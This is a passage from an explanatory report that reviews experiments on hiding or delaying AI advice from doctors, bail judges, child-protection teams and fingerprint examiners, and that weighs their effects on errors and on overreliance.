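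|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

At triage, the AI was better than the staff, so hiding some of its predictions deprived them of useful advice. Hiding protected the staff from worse advice at discharge, where they were better than the AI. Hiding beat every alternative only at discharge in Vanderbilt. In Boston, the staff would have made the best discharge decisions with no AI at all. When Brown and colleagues tried a simulated AI that was right 95% of the time, showing every prediction beat hiding some in all four comparisons. At triage in Vanderbilt, for example, showing every prediction scored 0.941 and hiding some scored 0.842.

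A hospital that wants to hide predictions should therefore first find out whether its doctors are better than the tool at the task. It should also check which patients lose the advice, since an auditor could learn to hide predictions mainly for one group. Brown and colleagues compared error rates by race, age and gender, and found that with the realistic AI, hiding some predictions was often fairer than showing them all.

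The simulated clinicians are a weak point because they respond only to alarms. Real clinicians might also be misled by a falsely reassuring prediction, or overlook something because a prediction was hidden. Brown and colleagues themselves warn that users may start to ignore predictions that appear only some of the time, or may learn that the tool hides its errors and put too much trust in the predictions it does show.

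### Clinicians in front of the gaps

Jabbour and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians, mostly attending physicians, who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. They wrote 45 cases based on real patients. The patient in each case could have one, several or none of the three conditions that the tool scores. The clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

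Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the tool's scores and 134 to see a display that replaced potentially harmful scores with the deferral message. The main comparison covers only the 28 of 135 scores that the hiding rule picked out, about nine in ten of which were wrong. It compares clinicians' decisions about the conditions those scores covered when they had no tool, when they saw the score, and when they saw the deferral message.

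| | No AI | Bad scores shown | Bad scores hidden, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives (treated without having the condition) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives (had the condition but went untreated) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians were 12 percentage points less accurate when shown bad scores than when working without AI, and seven points less accurate when the scores were hidden. The seven-point drop could be chance. Jabbour and colleagues compared each display only with the cases without AI, so they did not test whether the five-point difference between hiding and showing the scores could also be chance. The confidence intervals for accuracy with hidden and shown scores overlap heavily (40% to 69% and 36% to 65%).

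Hiding the bad scores prevented almost all of the extra needless treatments, but it did not reduce the number of conditions left untreated. Of every 100 conditions that patients did not have, clinicians treated 40 without AI, 55 with the bad scores and 41 when the scores were hidden. Of every 100 conditions that patients did have, clinicians left 31 untreated without AI, 41 with the bad scores and 42 when the scores were hidden.

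A hospital that looked only at accuracy would not notice this. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure. If so, hiding the scores removed the less serious kind of error and left the more serious one. Deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case is a separate calculation, but it requires both error rates.

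### Why deferral is different from no AI

When a breathless patient arrives, a tool might give scores of 85 for heart failure and 20 for lung disease, and display a message leaving pneumonia to the doctor's judgment. The doctor then has scores for two conditions and none for pneumonia, whereas without the tool she would have asked herself what was wrong with him.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons why the gap might lead her to miss the pneumonia. She may take it to mean that the tool found nothing, despite having ticked the box that said otherwise. She may also think first of the conditions whose scores she can see. She might then give diuretics for the heart failure, which seems to explain the breathlessness, and not get round to antibiotics. The study did not test either explanation. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when scores were hidden (1.27 on a scale from 1 to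 4) than without AI (1.17).

Another possible explanation is that everyone did the three cases without AI first, so tiredness or haste could have made clinicians in both groups miss more conditions in the later cases. Missed conditions did rise by almost the same amount in both groups. Random assignment makes the comparison between showing and hiding advice fair, but the comparison with no AI is less reliable.

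Hiding the bad scores seems to have helped clinicians more if they had prior experience with decision-support tools. Seventy-eight of the clinicians said they had used such a tool in their practice, and 181 had not. Among those with experience, accuracy fell from 61% without AI to 52% with the bad scores, and returned to 61% when the scores were hidden. They missed 35% of conditions without AI and 37% when the scores were hidden. Among those without experience, accuracy was 64% without AI, 52% with the bad scores and 55% when the scores were hidden. The share of conditions they missed rose from 30% without AI to 43%, whether the tool showed the bad scores or hid them.

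If experience made the difference, a hospital could teach its staff what a missing score means and get most of the benefit of hiding scores without the extra missed cases. But the experienced clinicians were also older, and more of them were men and physicians. Being a physician is unlikely to be the reason, since physicians as a whole regained only two of the ten points they had lost, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants regained 13 of their 18. Jabbour and colleagues call all of these subgroup results exploratory and ran no significance tests on them because the groups were too small.

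The study's other limits mean that withholding advice could work better or worse in practice than in the experiment. Clinicians completed the nine written cases online in about 20 minutes, for a gift card, and might take more care with real patients. A short training session might also have helped them more than a tick box did. But the researchers built their hiding rule from the correct diagnoses, which no hospital has when the patient arrives. Real software would hide more good scores and show more bad ones, so with these clinicians and this message it would probably do worse than the 55% that the experiment found.

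### One question or several

A notice of deferral can also help. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 online participants photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each contained an animal. All 80 photographs came from the small share on which the AI had deferred to people. Each participant saw 20 with no message, 20 with only a notice of deferral, 20 with only the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. Participants were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only the notice and 58.4% when they saw no message, a statistically significant difference. Overall, showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

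Showing people only the AI's prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others, to 41.9%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Bondi and colleagues attribute the larger loss to overlap between people's mistakes and the AI's. Where the AI was right, about 70% of people already agreed with it, so its advice could correct few answers. Where it was wrong, only about 45% agreed, so it could mislead many more. The same may happen in a hospital if the films an AI tool misreads are also the ones doctors find hardest, in which case the tool would add little on the easy films and do most of its damage on the difficult ones.

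The notice may have worked in the Serengeti task because people looked harder when it signalled that a photograph was difficult. They had only one question to answer about each photograph, so no other scores drew their attention away from it. By contrast, Jabbour and colleagues' patients had up to three illnesses at once, and their clinicians saw scores for some illnesses but not others. Bondi and colleagues did not expect their result to hold for other data or for experts. When two people who work with the Serengeti pictures took the survey, the notice helped both of them, but their results otherwise differed slightly from the other participants' results.

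The hospital's pneumonia tool gives one score per film, which makes it more like the Serengeti task, but its users are doctors with patients to treat, like those in the respiratory failure study. Until somebody tests single scores on doctors, the hospital can't know which result applies to it.

### When seeing the score does harm

Withholding a score can improve a decision only if seeing the score would have made it worse. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for such cases among 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read old chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford, with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

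The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its probabilities, they moved their own estimates toward them, yet on average they came no closer to the specialists' opinion because the good and bad effects cancelled out. Seeing the probabilities improved readings when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and made them worse when it was uncertain. It also improved readings for radiologists who were unsure and made them worse for those who, without the AI, had been confident that nothing was wrong. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

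A person who weighs evidence correctly can't do worse by having more of it, so the radiologists must have made mistakes in using the AI's information. Agarwal and colleagues find that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which the paper calls automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

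Suppose one film in ten shows pneumonia. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 50%. The AI tool, using the same shadow, puts it at 30%. Her estimate already accounts for the shadow, so the tool's lower figure should bring her down, perhaps to 40%. But if she treats the tool's estimate as independent of her own, she compares its 30% with the usual 10% and takes it as further evidence of pneumonia. This counts the shadow twice and, with the weight that Agarwal and colleagues estimate radiologists give to the AI, raises her estimate to about 59% when it should have fallen.

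The experiment contains many such readings. Where the independent-witness calculation pointed the opposite way from the correct one, seeing the AI's figure moved radiologists' estimates further from the specialists' opinion by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average distance of 0.22 across the whole experiment. Where the two calculations agreed and the radiologists did not overreact, seeing the figure moved their estimates closer by 0.095.

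Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most patients should go either to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees it. This supports withholding, but as part of a plan in which the AI decides the other cases by itself. A hospital that requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis can adopt only the withholding. The plan's benefit is also simulated, since each radiologist read whole blocks of films with the AI or without it. None of them worked with predictions that were shown for some patients and withheld for others, which is the situation in which the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study missed more illness.

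The results favour rules based on the AI's prediction over rules based on the doctor. The proposed division of cases depends only on that prediction, so a hospital could apply it to everyone. Radiologists did differ, and 48% of them improved with the AI. But Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis of their data in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. A program that singles out one doctor because of how similar doctors behave therefore has little basis for doing so.

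### Where showing everything did as well

Later work by two of the same economists is less favourable to withholding advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people online to judge whether statements were true, with help from an AI that gave the probability that each was true. They measured how often people were right at each probability the AI gave, used those results to predict how well several policies would work, and tested five of the policies in a second experiment. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

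The shape of the curve that plots people's accuracy against the AI's rating determines whether hiding the rating can help. Suppose the AI rates half of a set of statements as 30% likely to be true and the other half as 70% likely. If the system hides the ratings, people know at most that about half the statements are true, so they should do as well as they would with a rating of 50%. Showing the ratings is better if people's average accuracy at 30% and 70% is higher than their accuracy at 50%. Agarwal and colleagues found that the curve had this shape, so whenever a person had to decide, the best policy was to show the AI's full assessment.

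In this experiment, full disclosure did at least as well as hiding ratings. The most accurate policy let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest with its rating. Accuracy was not significantly different when people got those remaining statements without the rating. When people had to decide every statement themselves, showing all of the ratings was significantly better than showing none. A display with three levels, like a traffic light, did about as well as the exact ratings.

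The fact-checkers had no professional training, and their main mistake was overconfidence in their own knowledge, so the result may not carry over to radiologists. Uncertain predictions harmed the radiologists' decisions but only added little to the fact-checkers', possibly because the radiologists and their tool read the same images, while the fact-checkers and the AI may have drawn on different knowledge. A hospital that cites the radiology experiment to justify hiding uncertain scores should check whether its tool and its doctors rely on the same information.

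Improvements in AI also affect the comparison. The fact-checkers worked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the radiologists with a tool from 2019. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the fact-checking calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model from 2026, the best policy still left some statements to people but was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. A better tool makes fewer mistakes, so hiding its advice can prevent fewer errors. In Brown and colleagues' simulations, the case for showing predictions was clearest when the AI was nearly perfect. A hospital that justified its hiding rule with an old tool should therefore test the rule again whenever it installs a new one.

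All of these experiments used past cases or online tasks, so they can't show what happens to patients. Brown and colleagues propose a trial in which some clinicians would see a recommendation for every patient, some would have selected recommendations hidden, and some would see none. The trial would have to report missed illnesses and needless treatments separately. It would also have to last long enough for clinicians to get used to the hidden recommendations, since those in Jabbour and colleagues' study each saw the deferral message in only three cases.

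## What is known about judges, caseworkers and analysts?

Outside medicine, the experiment most favourable to withholding advice concerns bail. Noti and Chen recruited 1,096 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read about 50 criminal defendants and estimated the percentage chance that each defendant would commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial. The defendants were real people whom American courts had released, so records showed whether they had done either.

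### Bail predictions by lay people

Every participant had to enter an estimate before any advice could appear. The next step depended on which of five groups the participant was in. In the table, a false positive is a defendant whom the participant rated above 30% but who kept to the terms of release. A false negative is a defendant whom the participant rated at 30% or below but who broke those terms.

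| Advice after the participant's own estimate | Quadratic score | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| Shown in randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Shown in every case | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| Shown when a learned policy chose to | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Shown only when it was closer to the truth than the participant | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

The quadratic score is 1 minus the square of the error. Someone who puts the risk at 30% for a defendant who then breaks the terms is off by 0.7 and scores 0.51. The last row is an upper limit that no court could reach, because the software would need advance information about what the defendant was going to do.

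Noti and Chen trained the learned policy on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment, labelling each by whether the algorithm or the person was closer to the truth. In the new experiment, the policy made the right choice 74% of the time and showed the advice in 37% of cases. People who worked with it did significantly better than people who always saw the advice, but most of the improvement over working alone came from having any advice. Always showing it raised scores by 0.051, and hiding some of it added another 0.011.

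With the learned policy, people also raised far fewer false alarms than with constant advice, but they missed more of the defendants who went on to break the terms. About a third of defendants broke the terms, so among 1,000 defendants the learned policy would produce roughly 100 fewer false alarms and about 30 more misses. A court that considered a miss more than about three times as bad as a false alarm would do better to show the advice every time.

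People also gave advice more weight when they saw less of it. When the algorithm's estimate differed from their own, participants who always saw it adopted it exactly 31% of the time, compared with 74% for those under the learned policy. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, though they can't rule out other causes. If it holds for experts, a hospital or court that withholds some advice makes the rest more persuasive, including any that is wrong. A reliance model fitted when experts saw all the advice would then underestimate how readily they follow the advice they still see.

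People who always saw the algorithm's advice seem to have learned to imitate it. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero. People without advice did so in 10.5% of their predictions, and those predictions were more accurate than their other predictions. People who always saw the advice almost stopped predicting zero, even in their first estimates, while those under the learned policy kept predicting it (11.0%). This is some support for withholding advice to protect independent judgement.

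The participants were all lay people with no legal training, no hearing to conduct and no responsibility for a defendant, so a judge might respond to the advice quite differently. The experiment also did not test the usual court practice, in which the judge has the score from the start. Even participants who always got advice saw it only after committing to a view, which is the mildest form of withholding. The experiment therefore compared hiding some advice with delaying all of it, and hiding some had a small advantage.

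### A court with and without the score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether the person may leave on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or must deposit cash bail. The county wanted to give commissioners the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date and of a new crime from 1 to 6, flags a raised risk of violence, and leads to a recommendation on bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county withheld the assessment in half of the cases. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court employees numbered the cases as they came in and printed the assessment when the number was even.

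The final results are in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024). Withholding the assessment changed some decisions. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, commissioners gave a signature bond to 58% when they could not see the score and to 45% when they could. But the share of cases with a new crime was similar, at 27% without the assessment and 28% with it, and the researchers found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

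*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at 1,891 of the cases, using interim data. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% after seeing it. The share of people who had to post cash bail was nearly the same (25.2% and 25.6%), so the assessment mostly changed who had to pay. The judge's error rate stayed the same.

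That error rate is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a person on cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment solves this problem by making the two groups of defendants comparable. Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants in each group would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 50 of those 75 without the assessment and 52 with it, then 25 and 23 people had to post bail needlessly, a difference of two. The difference would still be two if the true number were 80, so researchers can compare needless bail in the two groups without knowing the total in either.

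Griffin and colleagues' best guess is that the trial found no effect because the scores separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly and because bail itself deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, even perfect advice could hardly have reduced crime, and the trial does not show whether commissioners use advice well, though it does show that hiding this assessment from them protected nobody.

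Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated the best rule for when to show the assessment. The rule withholds it in the vast majority of cases and shows it only when the scores for missed court dates and new crime are fairly high and the violence flag is raised. Compared with never showing it, the rule would prevent about one wrong decision in a hundred, which is a small benefit for a program that decides what a judge may see.

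*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced, before the final results were available, that the county would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020.

The same assessment made judges in Utah more lenient. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 9,855 cases in four counties. Judges there made the first bail decision from paper files, with no hearing and no lawyers, and they were much harsher than the assessment. They released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they could not see the assessment and 23.6% when they could. In Dane County, where the assessment was harsher than the judge, withholding it helped high-scoring defendants go free, but in Utah withholding it meant that more people had to find money for bail. Whether that was a loss depends on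 the value of avoiding needless bail. The estimated gap between judges with and without the assessment grew as Imai and colleagues gave more weight to avoiding it.

Other research suggests that judges filter advice for themselves. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises Stevenson and Doleac's study of Virginia, where judges passed longer sentences on people with higher risk scores but stayed lenient with young defendants whatever the score, and used the scores less over time. The promised gains in public safety did not appear. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm. Those who did were much less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances, and seemed better at picking out what mattered in the case report. A court office that hid scores from all 62 would treat them alike, although only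 some had shown they could do without the algorithm.

### Who sees the score in Allegheny County

The best-known case of a public agency withholding a score from some of its own staff comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in child protection since 2016. When somebody reports that a child may be in danger, the tool combines more than a hundred facts from county records into a score from 1 to 20 for each child in the household. The first version estimated the chance that a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, or that somebody would report the child again if it did not.

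The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that the call screeners who take the reports, and their supervisors, must generate and view the household's highest score before they decide whether to investigate. The caseworker who then visits the family doesn't get the score, "so as not to bias them", according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017). The department's current page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still names only screeners and supervisors as the tool's users.

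An investigator who knows that a family scored 19 may be biased by the score and read an untidy kitchen as neglect. If the investigation then leads to the child's removal, the county would count that as a correct prediction by the tool. Withholding the score from investigators protects the family from this self-fulfilling prediction and keeps it from distorting the tool's record. The department relied on the second benefit in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). After the tool was introduced, screeners sent investigators to more children who turned out to need help, without a substantial rise in the number of investigations. The staff who decided whether to open a case had not seen the scores, so deference to the scores could not explain the change.

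Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, two academics who reviewed the ethics of the tool before its launch, were also concerned for the families. In their analysis, which the county published in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), they recommend that scores go only to people who have the right training and need the information to protect children. A high score can stigmatise a family for something that may never happen, and staff may fall into confirmation bias, noticing whatever fits a view they already hold.

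This kind of withholding is much easier to defend than withholding based on a reliance model, because it covers everyone in a role, has a public reason, and doesn't depend on predicting any one person's weaknesses. The investigator also gathers new evidence by visiting the home, so the county wants her view to be a check on the score. A hospital could similarly show a score to the first reader of an X-ray and hide it from the second.

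### A trial of hiding the score from case teams

Screeners, by contrast, have minutes to decide and no visit to draw on. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested how a similar score affects this decision in a large Colorado county. Hotline workers there write down the allegation, and a team of about five meets the next weekday morning to decide whether to send an investigator. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly divided households with a total of 4,681 children into two groups. The team could look up the score for one group, after a member had read the whole allegation aloud, but saw no score for the other. The teams knew that a trial was running and that scores would be missing at random.

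Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries. On an index that combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect, these children did better by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). Teams investigated about the same share of families with or without the score, so those who saw it must have chosen better which families to investigate.

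The gains did not come from following the score, since teams with access to it did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The discussion notes suggest that the score saved teams from digging through a family's past records and left them more attention for the present allegation, such as who now lived in the home and what had changed. The gains were largest in complicated cases. The tool never received the text of the allegation, so the team always had important information that the tool lacked. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists had less of this advantage because they and their AI worked from the same film.

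The trial's evidence has weaknesses. Hospital visits only approximate abuse, the index result is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers specified the six outcomes in advance but not how to combine them. Still, the trial has strengths that the bail studies lack. Grimon and Mills note that about 170 workers took part, whereas the earlier Dane County analysis covered one judge. They also measured harm in hospital records that neither the workers nor the tool could influence directly.

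The trial hid scores from teams at random, so it does not rule out that hiding only the misleading scores could work better still. But an agency that proposed this would have to show that it improves on displaying the scores, which already seems to protect children. The researchers also estimate that teams with the score outperformed what the algorithm would have done alone.

Allegheny County reports a similar pattern for race. In *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), the department says that racial differences in outcomes shrank after it introduced the tool along with other policy changes. The tool's own effect is therefore uncertain. In Colorado, where assignment was random, teams with the score investigated fewer black children with low scores, though black children made up only about 4% of the sample. In bail decisions, by contrast, Noti and Chen found that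 the gap between mistakes that hurt black defendants and mistakes that favored white ones was smallest among people who saw no advice (0.094, against 0.152 with constant advice and 0.145 under the learned policy).

### Rank in fingerprint searches

Fingerprint examiners get advice in the form of a list. When police find a print at a crime scene, an automated system searches a database and returns the most similar prints, closest first. The examiner compares each candidate with the print from the scene and decides whether they match. The true match, if there is one, is usually at the top.

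In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) gave 23 examiners thousands of lists of possible matches from an automated fingerprint system as part of their normal casework. They moved the matching print to one of four positions on the list, from first to last. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) report a total of 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*. The position of the matching print affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. When examiners identified the wrong person, they were more likely to have picked a print near the top, even if the matching print was further down. The similarity scores that the system gave to the matching prints did not affect examiners' decisions.

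So examiners were influenced by rank but ignored the scores that produced it, and hiding the scores alone would achieve little. Bias from context and its remedies are among the main topics of the report on fingerprint evidence by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017). For search lists, the obvious remedy is to remove the rank by shuffling the candidates. The laboratory would also have to remove the scores, since an examiner could use them to restore the order.

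If examiners look less carefully at prints further down the list, shuffling could make them miss more true matches while reducing wrong identifications at the top. On a list of 15, a true match that the system would have put first would appear first only one time in fifteen. Examiners have no reason to give each print the same attention unless they know the order is random, so a laboratory that shuffled without telling them might miss more true matches without reducing wrong identifications. Shuffling also removes useful evidence, because the system is usually right, and examiners without the ranking have to spend as long on the fifteenth candidate as on the first.

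A laboratory could instead divide the work, as Allegheny County does. One examiner would use the ranked list, and a second would check the result against several candidates in random order, without knowing which one the first had chosen.

### Intelligence analysts

Little can be said about intelligence analysts, because none of these trials studied them, and results from doctors or bail judges can't fill the gap. A fingerprint comparison has a right answer, but an analyst may have to judge whether a foreign government intends to break a treaty, and the answer may never come out. Without it, researchers can't tell whether the analyst was right to follow the AI, so they can't measure overreliance. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* raises this difficulty for college admissions, where there is also no agreed right answer, and proposes measuring how far the algorithm's output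 sways the decision.

Analysts may also face an opponent who plants false evidence to mislead the AI, which rarely happens to a radiologist. A useful trial would need old questions whose answers are now known and analysts who don't remember the answers.

### Feedback, stakes and authority

The four groups differ in what they find out about their own mistakes, who suffers from those mistakes, and who may decide what they see.

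| Expert | Feedback on errors | Who bears them | Who can restrict information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judge | Only for people released | The defendant, or a victim of a new crime | Legislature and courts, by public rules |
| Child-protection worker | Mainly new reports about the same family | The child, or a family investigated needlessly | The agency, within state law |
| Fingerprint examiner | Little in casework, but complete when a laboratory plants known matches | A suspect wrongly identified, or victims if a culprit goes free | The laboratory, through its procedures |
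| Intelligence analyst | Often none | Hard to trace | The agency, under secrecy rules |

An institution can build a reliance model only if it has cases with known answers to train it on. A court has such answers only for people its judges released, and Noti and Chen's data had the same limit. A policy trained on these cases gets no information about the defendants whom judges thought too risky to release, though a judge may most want a second opinion on them. Fingerprint laboratories are in the best position to get such cases, because they can slip a known match into ordinary work, as Dror and colleagues did, at no risk to any suspect.

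The case for hiding advice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In child protection, a false alarm means an unwelcome visit, whereas a miss can leave a child in danger. This is a reason against a policy like Noti and Chen's, which reduced false alarms but increased misses. In fingerprint examination, a false alarm can send an innocent person to prison, so there is a stronger case for removing a cue that draws examiners to the wrong print.

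Institutions have the least authority to control what decision-makers see when those decision-makers are judges. Wisconsin law tells the judge which factors to consider, including ties to the community, and leaves the judge free to accept, change or ignore the assessment's recommendation. Dane County could choose whether to print the assessment. *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024) explains that the county's Community Justice Council wanted to test the tool locally before relying on it. In the trial, case numbers determined when the assessment was withheld, it was withheld from every party in the courtroom, and the result was published. The trial therefore avoided the problem of judicial independence that would arise if a program hid the score from one commissioner because she tended to trust it too much.

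Child-protection agencies have more discretion, though the law limits them too. Pennsylvania deletes reports of abuse from the county's system after a fixed period, which is one year and 120 days if investigators found nothing to support them. The tool can't use a report after that. The legislature decided that some information should stop counting against a family even though it may help predict harm. It set this out in a general rule that any caseworker can look up.

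## Can overreliance be reduced without hiding the advice?

An institution that is allowed to restrict what its experts see still has no good reason to do so if a milder measure protects patients or defendants equally well. If a doctor makes as few mistakes when the scores appear after a short delay as when they are hidden, the hospital gains nothing by hiding them. Pope's condition for hard paternalism, that no less restrictive alternative exists, therefore matters even to a hospital that acts only for its patients.

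Milder measures keep the advice available but change its timing, its wording or the effort needed to get it. They can replace withholding only if they make the doctor less likely to follow wrong scores without making her ignore too many right ones. Most of them lead her to reject more wrong scores and more right ones, so their value depends on how often the tool is right.

### A first opinion before the score

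People who see a number before making up their minds tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Showing the AI's score only after a doctor has entered a diagnosis makes her own judgment the starting point.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested delaying the AI's advice with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's confidence in each finding from the start, with a red triangle wherever it was 60% or higher. The other eight entered their answers first, then saw the same information and could revise.

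When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, answering first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% where the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% where the AI was right. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others, while the AI alone reached 94%. The groups were too small to confirm differences of this size.

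The radiologists who answered first hardly used the advice afterwards, so for them delaying it was close to withholding it. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. They also rated the AI as less useful than the other group did. The delay added no measurable time, as they averaged 189 seconds per X-ray and the other group averaged 191.

Anchoring also depended on whether the finding was critical. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 76% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing the flag. For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%.

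Doctors who work with language models seem more willing to change their minds. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) had five junior specialists diagnose difficult hormonal disorders alone and then review an AI agent's answers. When a specialist's first diagnosis was wrong, the agent's answer led to a correction in 35% to 47% of cases, depending on the specialist. The specialists also sometimes adopted a wrong suggestion. This agent could help more than the veterinary tool could, because its first choice was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for the junior specialists.

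*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders among 70 clinicians, with either the AI's opinion or the clinician's coming first. The clinician and a language model each assessed the case, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. The paper reports 85% accuracy when the AI's opinion came first, 82% when the clinician's did, and 75% when clinicians used traditional resources. A three-point gap in a trial of this size is little reason to insist on either order.

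Delaying the advice until the doctor has given an opinion creates a new problem with language models, because the model may read that opinion. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a later analysis of 58 cases from this trial. When the clinician had gone first, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The researchers had told the model to reason independently. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which examines eight models on published case records, treats a clinician's stated reasoning as an intervention because it can improve or worsen the model's advice.

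If an AI repeats a doctor's own diagnosis back to her, she may take it as confirmation. The hospital's pneumonia tool avoids this problem because its only input is the X-ray. A language model could be influenced by her first diagnosis, so the software should withhold it until the model has answered.

Delaying the advice restricts the doctor very little, and some professionals already ask one another to wait before giving an opinion. A pilot interviewed for *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) said that a captain should not name a favourite airport before the first officer has spoken, because the first officer will just agree.

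### Making people stop and think

A delay is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision, as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out does in medicine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of these functions in an online experiment with 199 lay people. Participants saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested both the ingredient and the replacement.

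Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people chose its wrong ingredient 64% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 48% of the time with a forcing design. In those cases, people with a forcing design still did much worse than people without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

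Forcing did not improve accuracy over all questions, so it must have reduced accuracy when the AI was right. The table implies that, in those cases, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and about 67% with forcing. If other tools showed the same five-point loss on right advice and 19-point gain on wrong advice, the two would balance when the AI was wrong about one time in five. With a tool that was wrong one time in ten, forcing would make people less accurate overall. This is a rough estimate, because the five-point loss could be due to chance, but it suggests that friction becomes harder to justify as tools improve.

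The forced wait would also use up half an hour a day for a doctor who reads 60 films. During the wait, participants saw the message "AI is processing the image", although the simulated AI had nothing to process. A hospital that copied this message would be deceiving its doctors to make them think harder, but it could show an honest countdown instead.

A button lets people see the advice with one click, but some may never press it. Buçinca and colleagues (2024), studying adaptive support, found that people who do not enjoy effortful thinking seldom ask for help when it is available on request. For them, a button has much the same effect as withholding the advice, although they can still choose to press it.

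### Did people dislike what helped them?

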